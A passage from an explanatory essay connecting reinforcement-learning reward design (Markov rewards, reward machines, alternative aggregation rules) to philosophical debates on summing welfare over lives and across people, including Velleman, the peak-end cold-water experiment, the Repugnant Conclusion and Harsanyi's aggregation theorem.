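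The lunch task breaks the condition on time because the value of Tuesday's soup depends on Monday's lunch. The designers can fix this by adding the previous day's dish to the state. They can then give a reward of 1 on Tuesday if the dish differs from Monday's and 0 in all other cases, so varied menus have a return of 1 and repetitive menus have a return of 0. This reward is Markov because the state includes the previous day's dish.

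*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general device for this. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them in response to events, and gives rewards that depend on its current state. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains that pairing the machine's state with the environment's state makes the task Markov again. The machine can record what was for lunch yesterday, but it can't keep an unlimited count of how often the robot has served soup, because its memory is finite.

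Designers could even put the whole history into the state. The reward that equals the change in utility would then be Markov for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially, reaching 1,024 after only ten lunches. The robot would almost never be in the same state twice, so it could learn little from experience. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are reasonable for an agent to learn.

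### Goals that memory cannot repair

Extra memory does not help if the preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as they can under constrained optimization. An example from Bowling and colleagues can be adapted to the care robot. Suppose the designers want the robot to complete as many tasks as possible but allow at most half an entry into Bob's bedroom on average, and the only task left is in that room. They prefer that the robot toss a coin and enter only on heads, because entering for certain would exceed the limit.

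Now suppose there is an even chance that Bob has locked his door, in which case neither plan achieves anything. Going in whenever the door is open now averages half an entry and half a task. That is within the limit and better than the coin toss, which averages a quarter of each. The designers' preference has reversed, which violates independence because the locked door affects both plans equally. The reversal also means that once the robot finds the door open, whether it should go in depends on how likely the door was to be locked. Bowling and colleagues think this is much harder to defend than giving up independence in the abstract.

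Risk aversion can cause the same problem. Suppose a designer scores each plan by its average return minus the variance of its return from run to run. A guaranteed return of 10 beats a guaranteed return of 0. By independence, an even chance of 10 or 0 should also beat a guaranteed 0, but it scores 5 − 25 = −20, while the guaranteed 0 scores 0. No reward function can represent this designer's preferences, however much history the state contains.

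Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, also question completeness. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted that every pair of experiences is comparable. A robot has to do something, so its choices will imply a ranking, but having to choose between two things doesn't show that either is better or that they are equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan advise continuing to use rewards where they fit and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

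### What the rewards measure

In the example with the outing and the medicine, the rewards of 4 and 10 summarize which gambles the designers said they would accept. Nobody measured how much good a medicine day does. The designers could have used 400 and 1,000 instead without changing any choice. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the symbols of a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that the rewards represent once they are combined.

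The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the five conditions, someone can choose rewards whose sum ranks the agent's options in the order the agent prefers them. It does not show that the rewards measure an amount of good that existed beforehand.

This also explains why adding one agent's rewards involves no comparison between subjects. Monday's reward and Tuesday's reward share a unit because the same function produces both, and the designers' willingness to trade one day against another determined their relative sizes. The only change still allowed is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, since adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of runs that differ in length. With two agents, there would be a separate multiplier for each, and the theorem doesn't relate the two. The same problem arises when Harsanyi applies these axioms to groups.

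Pitis borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. But Pitis's veil hides only which situation a single agent will start in.

### Rules other than the sum

Sometimes the rewards do measure something in advance, such as a day's profit or the number of completed tasks. The theorem then gives no assurance that adding them is right, because nobody constructed them to be added. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the reward function fixed and change how the agent combines its rewards. The choice of rule can decide which run is best, as in these three possible runs of the care robot, with one reward for each completed task:

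| Tasks completed each day | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | **16** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 9 | **9** | 0 | 3 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | **5** | **5** |

The usual training methods depend on calculating the value of a state from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. Tang and colleagues show that many rules other than summing allow this too. The maximum of a list of rewards is the larger of the first reward and the maximum of the rest. For the mean, the agent can track a count and a total, then divide at the end.

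One experiment trained a simulated lunar lander with several rules for combining rewards over time. With the discounted sum, the lander learned a smooth descent that saved fuel. With the maximum, it fired its engines aggressively and was more likely to crash, and with the minimum it came down cautiously. With the sum minus the variance of the rewards, it stayed in the air until the mission ended, because good and bad landings both produce extreme rewards.

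The team also trained an agent to choose investments by their Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return by its volatility. Over five runs, its average ratio on test data was 1.12, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The results varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence that the agent invests better, but they show that an agent can pursue a risk-adjusted ratio directly.

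For a given set of rewards, adding them up is a choice, and another rule can produce very different behaviour. But designers can often turn such a rule into a sum by changing the rewards. Suppose they want the robot's best single day to be as good as possible. They can record the best daily reward so far in the state and reward only the amount by which a new day exceeds it. The sum of the new rewards is then the maximum of the old ones. For example, the run 9, 0, 0 earns 9 + 0 + 0 = 9, the run 5, 5 earns 5 + 0 = 5, and the run 4, 4, 4, 4 earns 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4.

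## Whether the welfare of a life is the sum of its moments

Designers can often choose an agent's rewards so that they add up to the right total. A utilitarian has less freedom, because a person's welfare on a given day ought to depend on how that day goes for her, whether or not it makes sense to add the daily numbers. In the grid for Ann and Bob, Ann's total of 10 under Plan A came from adding 5 for each day, which assumes that the value of the two days together is the sum of their separate values.

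Applied to a whole life, this assumption is additivism, the view that lifetime welfare is the sum of a person's welfare at each moment, or the area under a graph of her welfare against time. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, names the hedonists Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley as its leading defenders. Many other philosophers reject it. If they are right, the utilitarian's sum has a problem even when it covers only one person.

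### Lives that improve and lives that decline

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, and leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through a disastrous middle age into a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the totals are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better.

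*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical version from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Two lives are each divided into five periods of twenty years. Welfare in one life rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90, and in the other it falls from 90 to 70, 50, 30 and 10. Both total 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, an additivist would have to call it the better life.

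An additivist might suspect that people who prefer the improving life are assuming that adults feel joy and misery more intensely than children do, which would make the totals unequal. Velleman doubts this, because people asked to explain their preference would be more likely to say that it is better for a life to get better than to get worse. His reply isn't conclusive, since people don't always know what they are assuming. He also points out that nobody who reads about a happy childhood in a biography thinks that its subject is "already fifteen years to the good", even though, on the additive view, every happy year permanently raises the lowest total to which a life could fall.

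Giving later years more weight could explain the preference, and the philosopher Michael Slote holds a view of this kind. Velleman thinks Slote has the wrong explanation. Suppose a politician can choose to have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the later decade would successfully end a long struggle and the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

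Velleman's strongest examples are pairs of lives in which welfare is the same at every moment. In one pair, ten unhappy years of marriage are followed either by happiness in the same marriage or by a divorce and an equally happy second marriage. In another, someone suffers a misfortune and then either learns from it or gets just as much benefit from reading an encyclopedia. Velleman thinks the better life in each pair is the one in which the bad time contributed to the later good. If so, no formula that uses only levels of welfare can be right, however it weights the years, because it would give both lives the same value.

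In *Aggregation Within Lives*, Temkin (2008) notes that many philosophers who object to adding welfare across lives have not challenged Henry Sidgwick's account of self-interest, which adds it up within a life. He suggests that talk of the separateness of persons has led them to misdiagnose the problem, which can also arise within a single life. For instance, he thinks it is sometimes better to spread bad things thinly over a long period and to concentrate good things in a short one, even though the sum is the same either way.

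### Putting the story into the moments

Dorsey agrees that a life like Velleman's improving one is usually better, but denies that an upward slope is good in itself. He compares two weekends. In the first, he watches football on Friday, drinks too much and spends Saturday and Sunday recovering. In the second, he wakes up on Friday with a hangover, slowly recovers and watches football on Sunday. The second weekend slopes upward, but Dorsey sees no reason to prefer it. He also thinks that in a whole life spent connected to a machine that produced bare sensations of pleasure, it wouldn't matter whether the pleasure gradually rose or fell.

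On his account, an upward slope is usually a sign that a person's long-term projects succeeded. The sign is imperfect, because a football player's career normally peaks much earlier than a baseball manager's, and the player's life is no worse for that.

A project's success depends on events at several times, so this explanation also counts against additivism if connections between those events can affect the value of a whole life but not a person's welfare at any one moment, as Velleman assumes. Dorsey lets them affect both. For example, he thinks that winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, is better at that very moment for a player who has worked for it for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and happens to win.

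Suppose that in the marriage example each of the ten bad years is worth −2 and each of ten good years afterwards is worth 5. The years add up to 30 in both lives. Velleman might value the life with one lasting marriage at 40, and so deny that its value is the sum of its years. Dorsey could value each bad year in that life at −1, because it led to something, and reach −10 + 50 = 40 by addition. Both then rank the lives the same way. Dorsey concludes that the appeal of improving lives can't show whether additivism is true.

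His solution has the same drawback as letting an agent's reward depend on its entire history. Almost any ranking of lives can be expressed as a sum, but nobody can work out Ann's welfare this year without knowing about the rest of her life, including the years still to come. Dorsey accepts this. He holds that O. J. Simpson's Heisman Trophy did him less good, even when he won it, because of his later disgrace.

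Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to keep the sum without this dependence on the future. They divide welfare at a moment into three parts: what the person enjoys at that moment, the moment's value in light of her past, and its value in light of what she expects or could expect. Suppose an actor, Val, wins an Academy Award after 25 years of obscurity. The award is worth more to Val than to an overnight success because it is now true of Val that years of struggle came first, but it doesn't make those years any better. This is like adding the previous day's dish to the care robot's state, which turned a fact about the past into a fact about the present.

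Hersch and Weltman can then say that Velleman described his two lives wrongly. If success is worth more after a hard childhood, the improving life has higher peaks than the declining one, and the totals were never equal. Someone could make the totals equal by adding a few pleasures to the declining life, but an atomist could then reasonably say that the two lives are equally good.

Hersch and Weltman's view has trouble with luck. Dorsey imagines a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before he would have finished his life's research, which a student then completes for him. Dorsey thinks the student's work makes Albert's life better. Hersch and Weltman can count only what Albert could have expected while he was alive, so on their view, his life is no worse if a freak accident wrecks the project after his death. They accept this, and compare effort to an investment, which people price by its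 expected return because they don't know the actual one. The comparison works well for judging whether Albert was wise to do the research, but it is less convincing as an account of how well his life went.

Additivism can therefore accommodate Velleman's examples, but only if welfare at a moment includes much more than the pleasure that Bentham and Edgeworth wanted to add. A hedonist can keep the simpler sum by insisting that the improving and declining lives are equally good. Bramble rejects the whole dispute because, he argues, only a life as a whole can go well or badly, so there is no welfare at a moment to add.

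### Conditions for adding experiences

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, ask the narrower question of when it makes sense to add up pleasure and pain over time. They call utility in Bentham's sense "experienced utility", and people's choices don't always reveal it. Suppose a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Judged by his choices, they have equal utility, even though one of them hurts him.

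Call the pleasure or pain of a single moment its instant utility. Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions for getting from there to the total for an episode:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change the total.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

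They prove that these conditions hold if and only if the total ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment a value of 0. The function v is there because the three conditions assume only that people can rank moments and recognize a neutral one. If the sizes of differences between moments are meaningful too, another condition can replace the third: raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better. The total is then simply ∫ u(t) dt, the area under the curve.

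In both versions, order makes no difference. The condition about neutral periods already implies that a pleasant hour is worth the same whether a neutral hour comes before or after it.

The third condition, a form of separability, looks false if the parts are activities. Someone may prefer an afternoon with a book to a strenuous walk after a morning of tennis, but prefer the walk after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the parts are levels of instant utility, and that tiredness from the tennis has already lowered the level for the walk.

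None of this refutes Velleman. His two marriages differ in value even though their records of momentary welfare are identical, whereas the theorem is based on the assumption that the record contains everything relevant. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already judged that experience is what matters, and a minute of physical pain is a good candidate. They don't endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern everything people do.

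### The cold-water experiment

People's choices may not follow the sum, even for a minute of pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students. Each student recorded his discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

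After 60 seconds, average discomfort was almost the same in both trials, at 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. In the long trial, it then fell by an average of 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds. Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, although the short one would have involved less pain overall. Among the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the running record of discomfort, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

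Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they tended to remember the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. Their choices correlated strongly with that memory (0.80) and only weakly with their judgments of length (0.16). Kahneman and colleagues explain this by what psychologists now call the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst and final moments and largely neglect how long it lasted.

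They also describe an earlier experiment in which people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. The readers judged the longer of these two episodes much less unpleasant:

| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Mean | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The longer episode contains everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort. It is worse if we sum the discomfort over time, but better if we average it or apply the peak-end rule.

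The effect also appears in hospitals. Kahneman and colleagues report a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer than necessary for half of them. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large and robust peak-end effect. Scharbert (2025) describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as mixed, because some studies found an effect of only the peak or only the end, or neither once they took the average into account.

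The cold-water experiment is good evidence that choices can be a poor guide to total pain, even when people have just experienced both options. Whether the students made a mistake is a separate question. Kahneman and colleagues think the students were mistaken, since nobody mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. People who compare descriptions of the two trials almost always prefer the short one.

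That case is convincing, but it depends only on the principle that extra pain with no benefit makes an episode worse. Velleman could accept that principle without accepting that welfare is a sum. The case is also weaker if a better memory brings some benefit, such as making patients more willing to return for a needed colonoscopy. Kahneman and colleagues leave open whether a doctor may prolong a procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it.

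The preference for lives that improve may partly be the peak-end rule on a larger scale. But the students' mistake doesn't show that Velleman's readers are making one, because the students sat passively through an episode of about a minute, which contained no projects or marriages that later events could redeem.

### Sums with different numbers of terms

The longer cold-water trial had more moments than the shorter one. When options differ in this way, adding the same amount to every moment can change which option has the larger sum. Suppose the care robot's timestep is a minute, and its reward reflects how much battery it uses. It can reach Ann by a steep ramp in 2 minutes at −1 each, or by a gentle path in 10 minutes at −0.5 each, and the episode ends when it arrives. The returns are −2 and −5, so it takes the ramp. If the designers add 1 to every reward, the returns become 0 and 5, and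 the robot takes the path.

Adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of an episode with T steps from G to

G + cT

If all episodes have the same length, cT is the same for each and can't affect their ranking. Here it is 2c for the ramp and 10c for the path, so the ranking reverses once c exceeds 0.375. The mean reward behaves differently:

| | 2 terms of −1 | 10 terms of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
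| Total | −2 | −5 |
| Total after adding 1 to each term | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | −1 | −0.5 |
| Mean after adding 1 to each term | 0 | 0.5 |

Once an episode ends, the agent earns no more reward, which is equivalent to earning zero from then on. Other things being equal, a positive reward per step therefore encourages the agent to keep going, and a negative one encourages it to finish. Similarly, in Bowling and colleagues' construction, a positive reward for a step means that the designers prefer that step on its own to no steps at all. Adding a constant to every step's reward, even just to make the numbers tidier, may therefore change the agent's task.

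The table could also describe two possible populations, one with two people at −1 each and the other with ten people at −0.5 each. A total utilitarian, who ranks populations by their total welfare, prefers the population of two. If someone adds 1 to every figure, she prefers the population of ten, even though adding 1 only moves the zero of the scale, as switching from Celsius to kelvin does, and changes nobody's life. Her ranking makes sense only if the zero marks something real, such as the point where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

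Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero of the utility scale open, so it can't supply that point. Kahneman and colleagues think that, for single moments, people can recognize a neutral point between pleasure and distress in their experience. They compare it to putting one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, where both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. That would give hedonists a zero, but someone who thinks welfare includes more than experience would need another.

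An average utilitarian, who ranks populations by their mean welfare, doesn't need a meaningful zero, but she has to count some strange changes as improvements. If eight people at −0.375 each join the two people at −1, the average rises from −1 to −0.5, although all eight have lives that are bad for them and nobody else is better off. The extra 4 in the table of discomfort ratings improved the mean in the same way.

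### Oyster-like lives and enormous populations

Summing welfare over a life also leads to strange conclusions. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a life rich in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an oyster-like life, which has hardly any consciousness and only a tiny surplus of pleasure over pain. If welfare adds up over time, the oyster-like life is better if it lasts long enough. For example, if a year of the excellent life is worth 100 and a year of the oyster-like life is worth 0.1, eighty excellent years are worth 8,000, and an oyster-like life is worth more than that once it exceeds 80,000 years. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it. Temkin, who argues against adding welfare within lives, calls it the Single Life Repugnant Conclusion.

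He takes the name from Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which concerns numbers of people. A large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would have more total welfare than ten billion people with excellent lives. If an excellent life is worth 100 and a life barely worth living is worth 0.1, the larger population must have more than ten trillion people.

Hersch and Weltman suggest that additivists could give excellent moments far higher numbers. That only delays the problem, because even if an excellent year were worth a million, the oyster would overtake eighty such years after 800 million years. Their better suggestion is that, on some theories of welfare, a barely conscious life may contain none of the things that make a life good, so its extra years add nothing. They also report that Bramble doubts whether many more moments of pleasure would add much to a life or,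 depending on the pleasures, anything at all. But a doubt about repetition doesn't help with Parfit's case, where each small pleasure may be new to the person who has it.

Broome's answer, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), is to count each person's welfare from a neutral level, ν, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The total becomes

(w₁ − ν) + (w₂ − ν) + … + (wₙ − ν) = W − nν

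This is the same operation as subtracting ν from every reward, so it can greatly affect comparisons between populations of different sizes but not between populations of the same size. With a neutral level of 1, each additional person at 0.1 lowers the total by 0.9, so no number of them can outweigh ten billion excellent lives. A vast number of people just above 1 still could, but that is easier to accept if a life at that level is reasonably good.

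A neutral level above zero implies that adding one person in torment can be better than adding many people whose lives are barely worth living. If the neutral level is 1, adding a hundred people at 0.1 lowers the total by 90, whereas adding one person at −50 lowers it by only 51. Setting the neutral level at zero removes this problem but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome doubts that anyone's intuitions about the enormous populations in that conclusion are reliable, which weakens it as an objection to a low neutral level.

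## What adding different people's welfare requires

A neutral level gives a welfare scale a zero, but adding Ann's welfare to Bob's also requires a common unit. Over two days, the care robot's three plans gave Ann 10, 6 and 6, and gave Bob 2, 5 and 6, assuming that one scale fits both people. Suppose instead that each person's numbers represent only that person's preferences. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten, or all of Bob's, then changes the unit but not the preferences, like switching from kilometres to metres.

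| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Ann's numbers × 10 | 102 | 65 | 66 |
| Bob's numbers × 10 | 30 | 56 | 66 |

Changing Ann's numbers puts Plan A first by a wide margin, while changing Bob's puts it last. If both changes are legitimate, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and the sum is meaningless.

People can assume a common unit of welfare without noticing. The economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou held that an extra pound does a person less good the richer she is, and concluded that moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, calls this a bad argument because the premise is only about how much good Ann's thousandth pound does her compared with her first, and has no bearing on what a pound does for Bob. Marshall and Pigou also needed to assume that everyone gets the same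 welfare from the same wealth, which Broome thinks is plainly false. Edgeworth had already noticed that some people may be more "susceptible" to the benefits of wealth, in which case the greatest total may require giving them more of it.

### Gains, losses and levels

Moving from Plan B to Plan A raises Ann's welfare by 4 and lowers Bob's by 3. To rank the plans by their totals, a utilitarian has to know that Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss, but doesn't need to know which of them is better off. Adding 100 to Bob's figure under every plan makes the totals 112, 111 and 112, which leaves the plans in the same order.

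Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this much information cardinal unit comparability. It allows anyone to replace each person's number uᵢ with

aᵢ + b × uᵢ

where the constant aᵢ can differ from person to person, but the positive multiplier b must be the same for everybody. The constants cancel as long as the same people exist under every option.

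Other rules need different information. A judge who cares only about the worst-off person picks Plan C, because the lowest figures under the three plans are 2, 5 and 6. Adding 100 to Bob's figures makes Ann the worst-off person under every plan, at 10, 6 and 6, and the judge switches to Plan A. She therefore has to compare different people's levels of welfare, but she doesn't need a unit. If everyone's original figures are squared, all the gains and losses are distorted, yet she still picks Plan C because its lowest figure is still the highest of the three. The totals of the squares are 104, 61 and 72, so a utilitarian who used them would no longer rank A and C equally.

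A hedonist might look for the common unit in experience. Edgeworth's just-perceivable increments of pleasure would work if each increment contained the same amount of welfare in everybody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) that a more sensitive person would then gain more welfare from the same improvement in her circumstances. Measuring pleasure by hormone levels or neural firing rates has a similar problem, because it assumes that the same physical change always does the same amount of good.

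### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi found an argument for adding that doesn't begin with a common unit. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick had all taken the adding for granted. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present Harsanyi's argument as a claim about what is good for people, following Broome, where Harsanyi himself wrote about preferences. It has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
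- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle, applied to gambles.

Suppose the best thing the robot can do for either person in a day is an outing, with a utility of 1 on that person's scale, and the worst is no help, with a utility of 0. Fetching medicine is as good for Ann as a 40% chance of an outing and a 60% chance of no help, so its utility for her is 0.4. Help out of bed is as good for Bob as an even chance of an outing or no help, so its utility for him is 0.5. The overall scale runs from 0, when neither gets any help, to 1, when both get outings. Let x be the overall utility of a day on which Ann gets her medicine and Bob gets help out of bed.

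The argument compares two ways of tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | Medicine for Ann, help for Bob | Nothing for either |
| Split toss | Medicine for Ann, nothing for Bob | Nothing for Ann, help for Bob |

1. Ann has an even chance of her medicine under both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of his help. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
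2. The joint toss has an overall utility of 0.5x, because tails is worth 0.
3. Let w be the overall utility of an outing for Ann and nothing for Bob. Medicine is as good for Ann as a 40% chance of an outing, and Bob gets nothing either way. By the Pareto principle, medicine for Ann alone has an overall utility of 0.4w.
4. Let v be the overall utility of an outing for Bob and nothing for Ann. By the same reasoning, help for Bob alone has an overall utility of 0.5v.
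5. The split toss is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4w + 0.5 × 0.5v. Since this equals 0.5x,

x = 0.4w + 0.5v

Overall utility is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. The same argument works for any other pair of utilities, and a longer version covers any number of people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute the addition to the laws of probability, which enter the argument through expected utilities. Under the Pareto principle, goods that arrive together then count as much as the same goods arriving separately with the same probabilities.

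These premises imply that an unequal outcome can be as good as an equal one, which troubles people who value equality. Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale with equal weights, and a fair coin toss gives Ann 12 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each expects 6, so by the Pareto principle the toss is as good as 6 each for certain. The two results of the toss are equally good overall, so the toss is also as good as either of them. Therefore, 12 for Ann and 0 for Bob is as good as 6 each. Anyone who disagrees has to give up a premise. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests giving up the Pareto principle for gambles, if expected utility is the right way to evaluate them. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond instead questioned whether the overall ranking should satisfy the independence axiom.

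### Equal weights

The premises require w and v to be positive, and the two must add up to 1 because outings for both people are worth 1. Any weights that meet these conditions are allowed. For example, an overall ranking with w = 0.99 satisfies every premise, although it counts an outing for Ann 99 times as much as an outing for Bob.

Textbooks often state the theorem with an unweighted sum, which is correct only because each person's unit is arbitrary. Someone can multiply Ann's numbers by 0.99 and Bob's by 0.01 and then add them, which hides the favouritism in the units.

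Equal weights take a further premise, impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Suppose that Ann at 10 and Bob at 2 is as good as Ann at 2 and Bob at 10. With the weights absorbed into the utilities, Harsanyi's sum gives

u_Ann(10) + u_Bob(2) = u_Ann(2) + u_Bob(10)

and therefore

u_Ann(10) − u_Ann(2) = u_Bob(10) − u_Bob(2)

A rise in welfare from 2 to 10 now adds the same amount to the sum whether it goes to Ann or Bob. This holds for any two levels, so the two utility functions can differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. However, impartiality makes sense only if Ann and Bob can be at the same level of welfare, and that already assumes their welfare can be compared.

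Harsanyi thought his conclusion would have force even for someone who doubted that such comparisons were factual. He argued that a rational and impartial person acts as if she compared people's gains, just as a rational person with little evidence acts as if she assigned probabilities to the possibilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem neither assumes nor yields comparisons of welfare. It adds positions on the overall scale. Adding Ann's good directly to Bob's would be meaningless without a common measure, like adding a length to a mass.

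Broome sees a closer connection. According to the philosopher Jacob Nebel's description of *Weighing Goods* in an online comment, Broome holds that we compare benefits to different people by deciding how much one counts against the other. This gives the weights a meaning but makes favouritism harder to identify, because someone who sets w at 0.99 can reply that outings do Ann far more good.

In another argument, Harsanyi tried to derive the comparison from a single person's preferences. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming Ann, with Ann's tastes, or Bob, with Bob's. The observer ranks getting medicine as Ann and getting help out of bed as Bob on one scale, so her preferences supply the exchange rate between Ann's welfare and Bob's. Another observer might have a different rate. Some writers have argued from the causes of people's preferences that all observers must agree,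 provided their preferences cover enough about each life, but Broome finds an error in that argument.

### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Even with equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, and Amartya Sen objected that these need not measure welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, Harsanyi's premises and impartiality all hold. Yet Plan C beats Plan A, although their welfare totals are equal. Utilitarians reject the resulting view, prioritarianism, which holds that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is.

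The economist John Weymark developed the objection more formally. Arrow's point about squaring the scale applies to any increasing transformation, because every transformed scale represents the same ordering of gambles equally well.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to follow the utilitarian formula while refusing to call it utilitarian, and described this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed the point, but for a good reason. He may have believed that a quantity is meaningful only if there is a procedure for measuring it, and gambles provide one. Sen accepted introspection as a way to judge how large a gain is. Greaves rejects both positions as general accounts of what gives a word its meaning.

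Greaves prefers a reply close to one of Broome's. People may be able to tell which of two lives is better even if there is no fact about how much better it is. Greaves compares this to moving boxes in a warehouse. A worker can tell which box is bigger by trying them in the doorway, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume until someone chooses one. Broome proposes using gambles to make that choice for welfare. If medicine is as good for Ann as an even chance of an outing or no help, its value to her is defined as halfway between theirs. Bernoulli's Hypothesis is then true by stipulation, and Harsanyi's sum, given impartiality, is a sum of welfare.

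Greaves also tentatively argues that Bentham and his successors wrote about happiness or welfare without fixing which of several quantities they meant. If so, Harsanyi gave the original doctrine a precise meaning it had lacked, rather than replacing it with a different doctrine.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he doesn't think they give a compelling ethical reason to measure welfare as they propose.

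The stipulation is most attractive to someone who has no other measure of welfare. Edgeworth had one, so he could object that Harsanyi was adding the wrong thing. But other measures also make strong assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that welfare adds up over time. They also ask how many people's small benefits would be as good as one person's large benefit. This assumes that welfare adds up across persons, so the answers can't support that claim.

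Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer another argument for Bernoulli's Hypothesis. Impartiality implied that Ann and Bob have the same utility function, apart from a constant, so the correct attitude to risks with welfare must be the same for them and everyone else. Neutrality seems the natural choice for this shared attitude because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also find it incredible that everyone must share an attitude to risk, which a critic could take as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

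Even if Sen is right, the theorem is important because it links the value of avoiding risk to the value of avoiding inequality, as Broome explains in *General and Personal Good*. Suppose Ann can keep a welfare of 6 or take an even chance of 12 or 0. If the gamble is as good for her as keeping 6, and the same holds at every level, the premises and impartiality together lead to utilitarianism. If the gamble is worse for her because losses matter more than equal gains, they lead to prioritarianism. Anyone who accepts the premises therefore cannot settle the questions of risk and inequality separately.

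### Anonymity and comparable units

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) reached the plain sum without using gambles. They started with welfare numbers that have a common unit but no common zero, and considered rankings that depend only on those numbers. Blackorby and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version of the theorem. A complete and transitive ranking of this kind is utilitarian if and only if it meets three conditions:

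- Anonymity: swapping which person has which number leaves an outcome equally good.
- Weak Pareto: an outcome that is better for everyone is better.
- Independence of zeros: adding a constant to one person's number under every option doesn't change the ranking, even if each person gets a different constant.

The robot's plans illustrate the proof. Plan A gives Ann and Bob (10, 2), and Plan C gives them (6, 6). Subtracting 6 from Ann's number and 2 from Bob's in both plans turns them into (4, 0) and (0, 4) without changing their ranking. These are equally good by anonymity, so A and C are too.

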